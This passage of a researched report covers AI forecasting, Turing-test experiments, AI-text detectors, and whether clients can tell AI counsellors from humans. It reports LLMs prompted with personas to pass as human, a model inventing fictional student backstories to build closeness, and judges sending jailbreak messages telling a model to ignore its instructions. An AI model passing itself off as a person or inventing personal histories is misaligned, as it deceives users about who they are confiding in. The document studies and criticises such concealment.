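The question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, is even stricter. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median date from 17 forecasters is December 2035. Mayland warns that a vague question may produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

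Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The 421 people in the 2025 survey came mainly through a newsletter about AI and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. People who think AI is overrated are less likely to subscribe to such a newsletter or complete its survey.

Money is another possible source of bias. *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims had "at least one eye on marketing". The heise online article *Google DeepMind CEO* calls the promise of AGI a fig leaf for burning billions of dollars. Hassabis gave a non-commercial motive, telling Axios in May that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments and economists take AI more seriously.

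Companies can also gain by making AI look less capable, because dangerous abilities attract regulators. Many people in the 2025 survey therefore expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores on the cybersecurity benchmark. Their median forecast was 62 per cent, but the reported score was 82, so they seem to have overestimated this motive. A forecast can also be accurate even if the forecaster has something to sell. In early 2025 Hassabis said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland gave this a lot of weight and put the chance of success by 2030 at 40 per cent, twice the panel's median. A rival solved one about twenty months after Hassabis spoke.

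Combining many forecasts removes some of these errors. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But shared errors remain, such as the belief in 2022 that LLMs would stay weak at mathematics. The median forecast, however, did no better than extending existing trends.

Perhaps the most difficult problem is how to interpret benchmark results as evidence about human-level AI. In January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions for the year, and in August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, and several AI systems had solved every problem at the 2026 Olympiad. But she could find no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party for about twenty guests. She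 had also thought this 80 per cent likely by the end of the year. Cotra notes that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

An older survey of researchers shows the same unevenness. The researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. AI could write the programs in 2021, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists laundry folding as not yet achieved. People who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may therefore still have predicted that it would do everything else sooner than it will.

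A good short-term record doesn't show whose long-term forecast to believe. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-term forecasts as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risks.

### What forecasts can support

People need forecasts even if they ignore them. A health service that starts training counsellors in 2027, for example, is assuming that it will need them in the 2030s. Dismissing forecasts can also be a mistake. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews admits to having once thought that devoting a career to AI was a bad bet for young researchers. Several of those researchers went on to lead the field.

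There are also some reasons to trust forecasts. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Forecasts become less reliable over longer periods, as Philip Tetlock found in a long study of political experts. But *Long range subjective probability* (2016) notes that this study did not show forecasts beyond three to five years to be useless, since it had no data directly on their usefulness.

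Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Simon expected AI to advance faster than it did, while AI reached the Olympiad milestone sooner than forecasters expected. Since nobody knows which kind of error today's forecasters are making, it is safer to widen the range of dates at both ends than to shift it earlier or later. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AI.

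A wide range of forecasts is still useful for planning. Human-level AI may be decades away or may arrive sooner, so the health service has reason to keep training counsellors while testing AI counsellors now. The range also rules out certainty that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 or that it won't arrive this century.

Forecasts can't support a plan that depends on one particular year. The institute's experts, whose median date was 2050, in effect gave a 40 per cent chance that their panel would recognise AGI between 2039 and 2065. That averages about 1.5 per cent a year, and the chance for 2050 is only slightly higher.

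## Can people tell an AI from a person in conversation?

Researchers can test in five minutes whether a judge can tell a chatbot from a person, while forecasts of human-level AI may take decades to check. In several recent Turing tests, judges could not tell the two apart, usually because the chatbot had instructions to act like a particular kind of person. Software does much better from the same conversations, so the chatbots do not imitate people perfectly.

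### Five minutes with two strangers

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported that LLMs had passed the three-party Turing test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full results and adds a longer test.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Each played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human. The judge chatted with a person and an AI side by side on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to decide which was the person. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the AI's replies arrived after a short delay that depended on the length of the messages. There were 1,023 games in total, and a typical conversation was only eight messages long.

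Some of the LLMs received only a basic prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. It also gave them useful background, such as recent news. Others received a longer prompt with a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows each system's win rate, or how often judges picked it as the human:

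| AI system | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA is a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules, and Jones and Bergen used the script in which it plays a psychotherapist. They included it because a win rate of 50 per cent could mean either that the AI was convincing or that bored judges were guessing. Judges who guessed would also have picked ELIZA as the human half the time, but they picked it in only 23 per cent of games. Several of the judges who picked it weren't guessing either, but reasoned that an AI wouldn't be so rude.

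GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate is strange in a different way, because a perfect imitation of a person should win about half its games. A judge who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73 per cent of the time, so its conversations must have differed from people's in ways that judges noticed but misinterpreted. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem, so one person might regularly beat another in the same contest. They add that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play a slangy 19-year-old. Either way, judges who are right 27 per cent of the time do no better than chance, so they could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person under these conditions.

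The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate and was the best of five prompts Jones and Bergen had tested beforehand. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be worse at working out how to do so.

### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, about things like the other player's day or job. In half of the games, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked about knowledge or reasoning, the kind of question Turing had imagined, in only 12 per cent.

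Judges did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions (for example, one telling it to ignore everything it had been told). Few judges tried either, and those who did may simply have been better judges. Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences such as being in love, which people have described at length in the text that LLMs learn from.

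Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing style, such as a typo or a casual phrase. They were more accurate when they considered how directly a player answered, or noticed that a player didn't know something any AI would know. Judges can evidently recognize a model by how much it knows, so to pass as a person it has to pretend not to know things most people don't know.

No measured characteristic of the judges predicted their accuracy among both undergraduates and online workers. Judges who knew more about LLMs or often used chatbots were not reliably better. The undergraduates did better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about the campus, but most of them still chose GPT-4.5 rather than the student as the human.

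Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online workers and a fixed length of 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59 per cent), Llama won 56 per cent and ELIZA won 17 per cent. Judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer.

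### Other tests, other results

In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter test, in which they followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could. Judges at a New Zealand university questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo for as long as they liked, and 36 out of 37 identified the machine. Another 37 judges played Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of them (43 per cent) identified the man. Judges identified the machine far more often than the man, so GPT-4-Turbo failed by Turing's own standard.

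Temtsin and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier tests to the lack of a time limit. Their own results barely support this, because judges who took longer were not significantly more accurate. The games with GPT-4-Turbo lasted 14 minutes on average, about as long as the games that GPT-5 later won. The prompt seems a more likely explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo had to play a student but answer "in formal language", which few students use in a chat. GPT-4o, a newer model, also lost 79 per cent of its games against people when it had no persona.

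A test in Finland supports this explanation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected GPT-5.2 to do badly in Finnish, because models learn from far less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. Their games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Each judge asked at least three questions and saw a person's answer beside the model's. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

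The model had written its own role instructions from the experiment description given to the human players. This counts against Bergen's suggestion that models are bad at working out how to seem human, at least for this newer model. The researchers did help in one way, by telling the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed an obvious clue.

Finnish judges paid most attention to personal details and to language, and language misled them. Many assumed that colloquial Finnish came from the person. One judge asked what the players would tell their ten-year-old selves, then based the verdict on a missing comma and a casual word form. When judges relied on language, the share of wrong verdicts was 35 percentage points higher than the share of right ones. When they looked for known weaknesses of LLMs, the share of right verdicts was 29 points higher, though only 24 verdicts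 were based on this approach.

If we leave out the undecided verdicts, the 36 Finnish games are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35 to 67 per cent. That range is too wide to show that the judges had no ability at all, but it rules out anything like the 97 per cent in New Zealand.

People did better in a small test of group chats. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) had people and LLMs chat anonymously in groups of four for three minutes, then asked every member, including the LLMs, who was human. The 17 people scored 72 per cent and the LLMs 47 per cent. Di Maio and colleagues describe their scoring inconsistently, so these figures are hard to compare with the others. The models were also small and easy to spot. People's messages averaged five words, while the models' were more than three times as long and contained about half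 as many spelling mistakes.

Di Maio and colleagues also describe *Human or Not?*, an online game from 2023 with over 1.5 million players. Players chatted with one partner for two minutes, then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. They were right 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent when the partner was a bot.

### Is there a difference to notice?

Judges in a Turing test may do no better than chance either because the AI's text is so like a person's that nobody could tell them apart, or because the judges miss differences that exist. The test gives the same result in both cases. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to find out which explanation is correct.

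Researchers asked people and GPT-5 to explain what characters were thinking in short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings. They kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify a source by its mistakes. Each judge read a story with one human answer and one from GPT-5, and was asked either which answer was the human's or which was the AI's. In all, 1,920 people made one judgement each about GPT-5, and 1,904 others did the same for GPT-4.

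Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier on twelve features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and typos. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent. GPT-5 therefore wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did, but the classifier could still usually distinguish its answers from human ones.

Most people could not reliably identify the AI's answer. Zhao and colleagues report sensitivity (d′), which measures how well a judge separates two sources, with 0 meaning not at all. For GPT-5's answers, people had a d′ of 0.77 when they looked for the AI's answer and 0.27 when they looked for the human's, which correspond to being right roughly 65 and 55 per cent of the time. The two tasks are logically the same, because anyone who finds the AI's answer has also found the human's. Perhaps people have a clearer idea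 of how AI writes than of how people write.

The judges probably did poorly because they relied on an outdated clue, the length of the answers. GPT-4 tended to write longer answers than people, and judges who treated long answers as artificial did well against it. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but judges still gave weight to length and made little use of typos and punctuation, which had become better clues. Frequent chatbot users made better use of these new clues when they were looking for the AI. Jones and Bergen found something different, but their judges faced models posing as human.

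GPT-5 was a much better judge than people, with a d′ of about 2 in both tasks, but it was worse at explaining its choices. For example, it reported treating detailed answers as a sign of AI, when it was in fact more likely to judge them human. People described how they had judged more accurately.

### AI judges and text detectors

Zhao and colleagues used written answers from a model that had not been told to seem human. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, tested AI judges on real attempts to deceive. They used 557 pairs of conversations, one with a person and one with an AI, from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original human judges had been right about 54.6 per cent of these pairs.

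GPTZero, a commercial detector, got 89.4 per cent right. It relies on statistical patterns in the text, such as how predictable the words are to a language model. Among the LLMs, Claude Opus 4.6 got 77.9 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 75.9 per cent. So most of these conversations contained enough information to identify the AI, but the human judges missed it.

The persona that fooled people also fooled the LLMs:

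| Judge | AI without persona | AI with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human judges | 68.5% | 39.9% |

GPTZero was about as accurate with the persona as without it, presumably because slang and a shy manner don't remove the statistical patterns it detects. It identified ELIZA only 59 per cent of the time, while both LLMs identified ELIZA every time. ELIZA's replies are obviously mechanical to anyone who follows the conversation, but they don't have the statistical patterns of an LLM's text. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects LLMs rather than AI in general.

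These scores may overstate how well the AI judges can identify an AI. The best judges are newer than the models they had to identify and may have seen text from those models in training, so they could do much worse against a new model. The human judges also asked questions designed to expose a machine, and an ordinary conversation might contain fewer clues. On the other hand, the AI judges only read transcripts and could not ask their own questions.

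### How well could the best judge do?

There is a mathematical limit on how well any judge can do, whether human or machine. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a person or an AI. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a person would write text *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the AI would. The total variation distance between the two sources is

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the two sources write every text equally often and 1 if they never write the same text. The best possible judge always picks the source that is more likely to have written the text, and is right with probability

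½(1 + TV)

Suppose typos are the only clue, and they appear in 40 per cent of people's messages but 10 per cent of the AI's. Then TV is 0.3, so even the best possible judge, seeing one message, would be right only 65 per cent of the time.

A judge in a three-party test has two texts to compare. Suppose each text gives the judge an impression of how human its writer is. These impressions vary from text to text along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and people's texts seem more human on average by an amount d′. If the judge picks the text that seems more human, the difference between the two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The judge is therefore right with probability

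Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. (Zhao and colleagues calculate d′ for the order of the two answers rather than for each answer, so their figures convert to accuracy as Φ(d′/2) instead.)

Under the same assumptions, a judge who sees only one text is right with probability Φ(d′/2), which is lower than for a judge who compares two. GPTZero's 89.4 per cent accuracy on pairs implies a d′ of about 1.8, so its expected accuracy on single conversations is about 81 per cent. Hager and colleagues measured 77 per cent. Someone who talks to one chatbot has a harder task than a judge in a three-party test, because there is no person to compare it with.

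Longer conversations should help judges tell an AI from a person. If each of *n* messages provides independent evidence, averaging across them reduces the random variation but leaves the average difference unchanged, so d′ grows by a factor of √*n*. With a d′ of 0.3 per message, a judge would be right 58 per cent of the time after one message and 93 per cent after fifty.

Real judges fall well short of this, partly because messages aren't independent. A model with a slangy persona uses slang in every message, so the tenth slangy message adds little to the first nine. If the impressions from any two messages have a correlation of ρ, then d′ grows only by a factor of

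√(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

which never exceeds 1/√ρ. Even a modest correlation makes a large difference:

| Messages | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 10 | 75% | 66% |
| 50 | 93% | 68% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 68% |

A judge can get past that ceiling only by finding a different kind of evidence. Asking another question about hobbies will probably get more of the same slang, but sending a string of random letters may get a new kind of reply.

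Judges also misread the evidence they have. The formulas assume that a judge knows whether each clue suggests a person or an AI, but the Finnish judges took colloquial language as a sign of a person when it was not. When a judge misreads a clue like this, extra messages only make them more confident in the wrong answer. The classifier that beat people in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was trained on answers labelled with their true source, while each person made a single judgement without practice. Jones and Bergen suggest that practice with feedback, or a reward for being right, might make judges more accurate. People who chat online rarely find out whether they guessed correctly, so they have little chance to learn.

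### Imitating someone the judge knows

In all these tests, the AI only had to pass as human. Passing for a particular person should be harder, because friends know how that person talks. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who are you?* with the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats by text for up to ten minutes with someone they know and with an impostor, and has to say which is which.

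The first thirty rounds were played among groups of friends, with no AI involved. Judges identified the right friend in 17 of them, which is not clearly better than guessing. The rules made the task harder than it would be in ordinary life, because players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask, for example, what they had given each other for a birthday.

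The researchers then built an AI imitation of the lead author from about 434,000 messages that he and the people he talked to had written over a decade. They added a personality test, a description of his writing style and a short autobiography. The model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had no special training. It received the most relevant old messages along with each new turn of the conversation. The judges were friends and colleagues who had known him for between two and thirteen years, and nobody told them an AI was playing.

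When the AI competed with a friend who was pretending to be the author, judges took the AI for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, judges correctly chose him in 13 of 20. Neither result is clearly different from chance. The second is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent, so the judges, who were the author's friends, may have been guessing or may have been quite good at recognising him. If their true accuracy were 65 per cent, an experiment would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of showing that they did better than chance.

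Afterwards, some judges said the AI had overdone the author's habits, using too many emojis and bringing in a favourite phrase too early in the conversation. One judge insulted it and grew suspicious when it didn't object, because the real author would have. But only 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected an AI, even when the researchers asked them directly.

Other experiments suggest that people are better at spotting an AI imitation of someone they know. In the *Individual Turing Test*, by Wellyanto and colleagues, acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely a certain person was to have written them. Current imitation methods failed to fool the acquaintances but did far better with strangers. In another study, *IMPersona*, the best imitation fooled judges who knew the person 44.4 per cent of the time, and it needed both special training and a memory system.

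### Voice and video

Every test described so far used only text. In principle, adding sound and pictures can't make the best possible judge less accurate, because that judge could ignore them if they were useless. An ordinary judge might do worse with them, because a familiar voice is reassuring and may lead people to stop looking for other clues.

Most research on this uses recordings. In 2023 Kimberly Mai and colleagues found that listeners correctly identified artificial speech 73 per cent of the time, and hearing examples beforehand improved this only slightly. Matthew Groh and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary viewers spotted faked videos about as accurately as a leading detection program, though the two made different mistakes. Artificial voices and faces have improved since then, so people would probably do worse now. But someone on a live call, unlike a listener to a recording,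 can interrupt the speaker or ask them to sing.

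## Can clients tell an AI counsellor from a human one, and does it matter to them?

Unlike judges in a Turing test, clients usually assume that a person is replying. Few ethics committees would let researchers secretly replace a distressed client's counsellor with a chatbot, so most studies have asked other people to read what counsellors and chatbots wrote.

### Judging written sessions

In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), thirteen experts, most of them clinical psychologists, wrote replies to 18 short scenes from couple therapy, knowing they were competing with ChatGPT. The experts voted for the best human reply to each scene, and the researchers picked ChatGPT's best. Then 830 Americans read one of the two winning replies to each scene, chosen at random, and said whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written it.

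Participants correctly identified the source of 56.1 per cent of the therapists' replies and 51.2 per cent of ChatGPT's, an average of about 54 per cent. That corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.18, close to the zero expected from guessing.

Accuracy varied widely between scenes. For one scene, 78 per cent of readers recognised the therapist's reply as human. For another, only 33 per cent did, and the rest attributed it to ChatGPT. About 400 people read each reply, so chance can't explain a gap this big. Readers evidently shared ideas about how a therapist sounds, but these ideas misled them nearly as often as they helped. Readers also seem to have made little use of length, although ChatGPT's replies were almost twice as long as the therapists'.

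Experts did no better in a study of motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor draws out a client's own reasons for changing a habit such as drinking. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) had an addiction psychiatrist write the counsellor's side of 96 sample sessions. Two LLMs each wrote their own version around the same client lines. Two other psychiatrists labelled all 288 transcripts as human or AI, knowing that about two thirds were AI.

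Their accuracy was 56 per cent, which sounds slightly better than a coin toss. But a judge who ignored the transcripts and wrote "AI" on every one would have been right 67 per cent of the time. A judge who wrote "AI" on two thirds of them at random would have been right with probability

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 ≈ 56 per cent

which is what the psychiatrists achieved by reading them. They labelled 51 per cent of the human transcripts as AI, compared with 57 per cent for one model and 60 per cent for the other. Those differences could easily be due to chance, and the corresponding values of d′ are only 0.17 and 0.25.

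The two psychiatrists also barely agreed with each other. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both had learned to recognise AI, they would have agreed much more often, so they were probably guessing or relying on different clues.

Kuhail, Alturki and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Human vs Human-AI Therapy*, showed 63 therapists transcripts from the early stage of therapy, when a client first explores the problem. Some clients had talked to a human therapist and others to a chatbot called Pi. The therapists identified the transcripts correctly 53.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and on average they rated Pi's sessions higher.

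The psychiatrists' accuracy was also about 54 per cent, if human and AI transcripts are weighted equally. The therapists and psychiatrists, who conduct such conversations for a living, therefore did about as badly as the public.

### What a client could notice

None of these judges was a client, and they were mostly comparing AI with carefully written human replies. But Jha and colleagues also recorded 34 real sessions, in which the psychiatrist typically spoke 7 words at a time. Three LLMs replying to the same patients typically used between 27 and 46. When one patient said he had never drunk until he graduated because he was more into sports, the psychiatrist said "Okay", while each model praised or interpreted his choice in a full sentence. The two judges never saw these sessions, and might have done much better with them. Reply length may not remain a useful clue, though, because a developer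 could tell a model to be brief.

A long course of counselling should also make an AI easier to detect than a short one, because a client who sees the same counsellor for months gets evidence that a single transcript lacks. A human counsellor catches colds, goes on holiday and sometimes forgets the name of a client's sister. On a video call, the client can see whether the counsellor's face reacts to bad news. An AI that only exchanges messages can avoid many of these tests.

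How distress affects a client's ability to tell the difference is less clear. Someone who has just described an assault may pay close attention to whether the reply sounds sincere, or may badly want to believe that a person is listening.

People who have no reason to suspect AI seem easy to fool. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, told 359 German students they would chat online with another student. About half received answers from an LLM and the rest received answers from a human, all prepared in advance. The researchers excluded only six people for doubting that the conversation was live. However, the students had little chance to find out, because both sides answered a fixed list of questions and couldn't ask their own.

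### Clients who suspect a human counsellor

Clients can also mistake a human counsellor for an AI. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, examined 75,777 WhatsApp conversations on the Vandrevala Foundation's crisis line in India between May 2024 and March 2025. Trained human counsellors handled every conversation, and the foundation forbade them to use AI in the chats. Clients suspected that the counsellor was an AI in 1,157 conversations, or 1.5 per cent. The share rose from 0.8 per cent in June 2024 to 2.6 per cent in March 2025.

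The true figure is probably higher, because an LLM searched the conversations only for explicit questions about bots or AI. It was told to leave out vaguer ones, such as "Are you real?", and it couldn't count clients who kept their doubts to themselves. Some suspicions may have been about the automated messages that open many of the chats. A few may have been correct, since Shah and colleagues can't rule out that some counsellors broke the rule.

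In about half of the conversations, the counsellor had done nothing obviously suspicious. In the rest, the most common trigger was a question the counsellor hadn't answered directly (231 cases), followed by repetitive replies (188), impersonal replies (161) and long delays (110). These figures are rough, because people labelling the same conversations often disagreed about the trigger. Still, most of the triggers are signs of a busy person following a script or handling several chats at once. Long delays are an especially poor clue, since a chatbot usually answers within seconds.

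The idea of AI upset some clients. One wrote "I feel ignored", and another asked to end the session, saying ChatGPT could already provide comforting words. Of the 1,157 clients, 250 said clearly that they didn't want an AI, and only two said they would prefer one. Another client had assumed the counsellor was a bot and apologised for being rude.

Counsellors usually reassured the client that they were human. After these 975 cases of reassurance, 55 per cent of clients became less suspicious and 28 per cent moved on. In the other 182 cases, the counsellor avoided the question and returned to the client's problem. Clients then ended the conversation in 31 per cent of these cases, compared with 3 per cent after reassurance.

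Shah and colleagues conclude that reassurance works much better, but they did not assign the responses at random. In 133 of the 182 cases of avoidance, the counsellor had already been failing to answer the client's questions. Those conversations may have been going badly anyway, so the gap probably overstates how much reassurance helps.

A counsellor's assurance that they are human is also weak evidence. One counsellor wrote, "I assure you; this is not ai!", but a chatbot could send the same message. Such reassurance calms clients who trust the service, but they can't tell from it whether their trust is justified.

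These false alarms matter because a client who suspected every counsellor would catch every AI without being able to tell it from a human. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clients have an AI counsellor, and that clients judge as well as the readers in Hatch and colleagues' study. About 51 of the 100 would correctly suspect an AI, but about 395 of the 900 with a human counsellor would wrongly suspect one too. Only about 11 per cent of the suspicions would be correct, barely more than the 10 per cent expected if clients picked counsellors at random.

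### Does it matter who clients think is replying?

Hatch and colleagues also asked readers to rate the replies on qualities such as understanding and care, on a scale from 5 to 35. ChatGPT's replies scored 1.6 points higher than the therapists'. Ratings differed more by who readers thought had written the reply. Replies they attributed to a therapist scored 5.7 points higher than those they attributed to ChatGPT. This doesn't show that the belief caused the higher rating, because readers may have assumed that cold replies came from ChatGPT.

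Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation in their own lives, then sent them a reply written by a person or an AI and labelled at random as one or the other, so the label could be false. AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that with truthful labels the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by both.

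Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote every reply but some were labelled as human. People found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The label mattered most when the reply expressed shared feeling or care. That makes sense, because a sentence such as "my heart aches for you" is only true if the writer has feelings, whereas a summary of the client's problem can be accurate whoever wrote it. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, reports that people's beliefs about the source had a similar effect on their ratings of therapy transcripts.

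Even a suspicion that AI had helped a human writer made replies seem less empathic in Rubin and colleagues' studies. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar effect for medical advice. People rated advice labelled "human" as more empathic than advice labelled "AI" (by 0.27 standard deviations) or "human + AI" (by 0.26). Saying that a doctor had used AI therefore lowered empathy ratings about as much as saying that AI had written everything. The effect is small, though. A random rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group only about 58 per cent of the time.

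Kleinert and colleagues tested whether labelling a partner as human or AI affected how close students felt to them after about 15 minutes. Each student and their partner took turns answering increasingly personal questions, and the student then rated their closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles. When all partners were labelled human, students felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the human (3.85). In a further experiment, some students were told that their partner was an AI. Across both kinds of partner, closeness averaged 4.17 with a human label and 3.72 with an AI label. Students who thought they were talking to an AI still felt about one point closer at the end than at the start.

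The AI's advantage when it was labelled as human seems to have come from the amount of personal detail in its answers. Those details were fictional, because the researchers had told the model to invent six students and answer as them. A counsellor who won a client's trust with stories about an invented childhood would be doing something quite different from listening well.

People also prefer human support when they can choose. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a painful event, such as a father's sudden death, and choose whether a person or an AI would comfort them. In three studies, participants chose the person 57 to 62 per cent of the time, yet rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's lead in ratings shrank from nearly a point on a seven-point scale to about a fifth of a point when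 the human replies came from people chosen for their skill, including trained crisis responders. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, Rubin and colleagues' participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's answer rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

Knowing that a counsellor is an AI may even help clients with some problems. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, report six studies in which 3,341 working Americans received support after a minor slight, such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when they thought the support came from an AI, and they felt better as a result. They also expected so little empathy from an AI that it easily exceeded their expectations. A client who is ashamed of a gambling debt might therefore talk more freely if they know they are talking to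 a chatbot. However, the researchers measured well-being immediately after a short exchange and didn't study serious distress.

People confide in machines even when they know they are talking to one. *To chat or bot to chat* describes how the assistant of ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, began telling the program personal things despite knowing its purpose and limits. Labelling a counsellor as an AI probably does most harm when the client wants somebody to care, and least when the client mainly fears being judged. Nearly all this evidence comes from ratings made within minutes of a short exchange, so it can't show whether clients who know their counsellor is an AI recover more slowly.

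### Is concealment wrong if the help works?

Suppose a widow talks to an online counsellor called Anna every week for a year. She sleeps better, goes back to work and never learns that Anna is an AI. On one view, the service still wronged her, because she agreed to tell her secrets to a person and the service knew she might have refused if it had told her the truth. Her recovery doesn't change this, just as a patient who refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds is wronged by a surgeon who secretly gives one, even if it saves the patient's life.

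This argument depends on whether clients care that their counsellor is human, and many do. The 250 people on the Indian crisis line who said they didn't want an AI raised the matter despite being in distress. The service may also have lied to the widow more than once. If Anna wrote that she knew what it was like to lose someone, that was false too. Wenger and colleagues note that some critics consider all expressions of empathy by AI deceptive, since it has no feelings to share. The argument doesn't depend on this view, because a client who knows that her counsellor is a machine can decide for herself how to take its sympathy.

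Wenger and colleagues describe an opposing "recipient-focused" position, which holds that what matters is whether a person feels comforted and understood, whatever the source. Its defenders point out that an AI doesn't tire of other people's troubles and is available almost anywhere. They could add that human counsellors also pretend. A therapist at the end of a long day may sound warm while feeling bored, and few people would think she has to tell the client. If a truthful label makes the same words less comforting, it leaves the client worse off by this standard.

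But this is a better argument for using AI counsellors than for hiding them. A service that cares only about results also has to consider what happens if the client finds out. Suppose concealment brings a benefit *b* as long as it lasts and does harm *h* if the client discovers the truth. Concealment is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below

*b* / (*b* + *h*)

If discovery would do five times as much harm as concealment does good, concealment is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below one in six. A 1 per cent risk in each weekly session adds up to about 33 per cent over 40 sessions. The benefit of concealment also looks small, since the AI label in Kleinert and colleagues' study lowered closeness by less than half a point on a nine-point scale. Other clients would suffer too, because every exposed case would give people using services like the Indian crisis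 line more reason to doubt a human counsellor.

Hiding that a counsellor is an AI might still produce better results in a single short conversation, for example with a suicidal caller who would hang up on a machine. Someone who thinks that only results count should accept concealment in that case, but someone who gives more weight to consent may not. In longer counselling, a service could ask clients in advance whether they are willing not to know who is replying. That would respect their choice, but the results for "human + AI" advice suggest that even mentioning AI might reduce the comfort they get.

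### What the law requires

Lawmakers in Europe and several American states already require AI to be disclosed in at least some cases. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. That exception would hardly apply to an AI that passes for a human counsellor.

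| Place | Main rule | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers must inform people that they are interacting with an AI, by the first interaction at the latest | August 2026 |
| Illinois | Nobody may use AI to conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions on its own, though licensed professionals may use it for supporting tasks | August 2025 |
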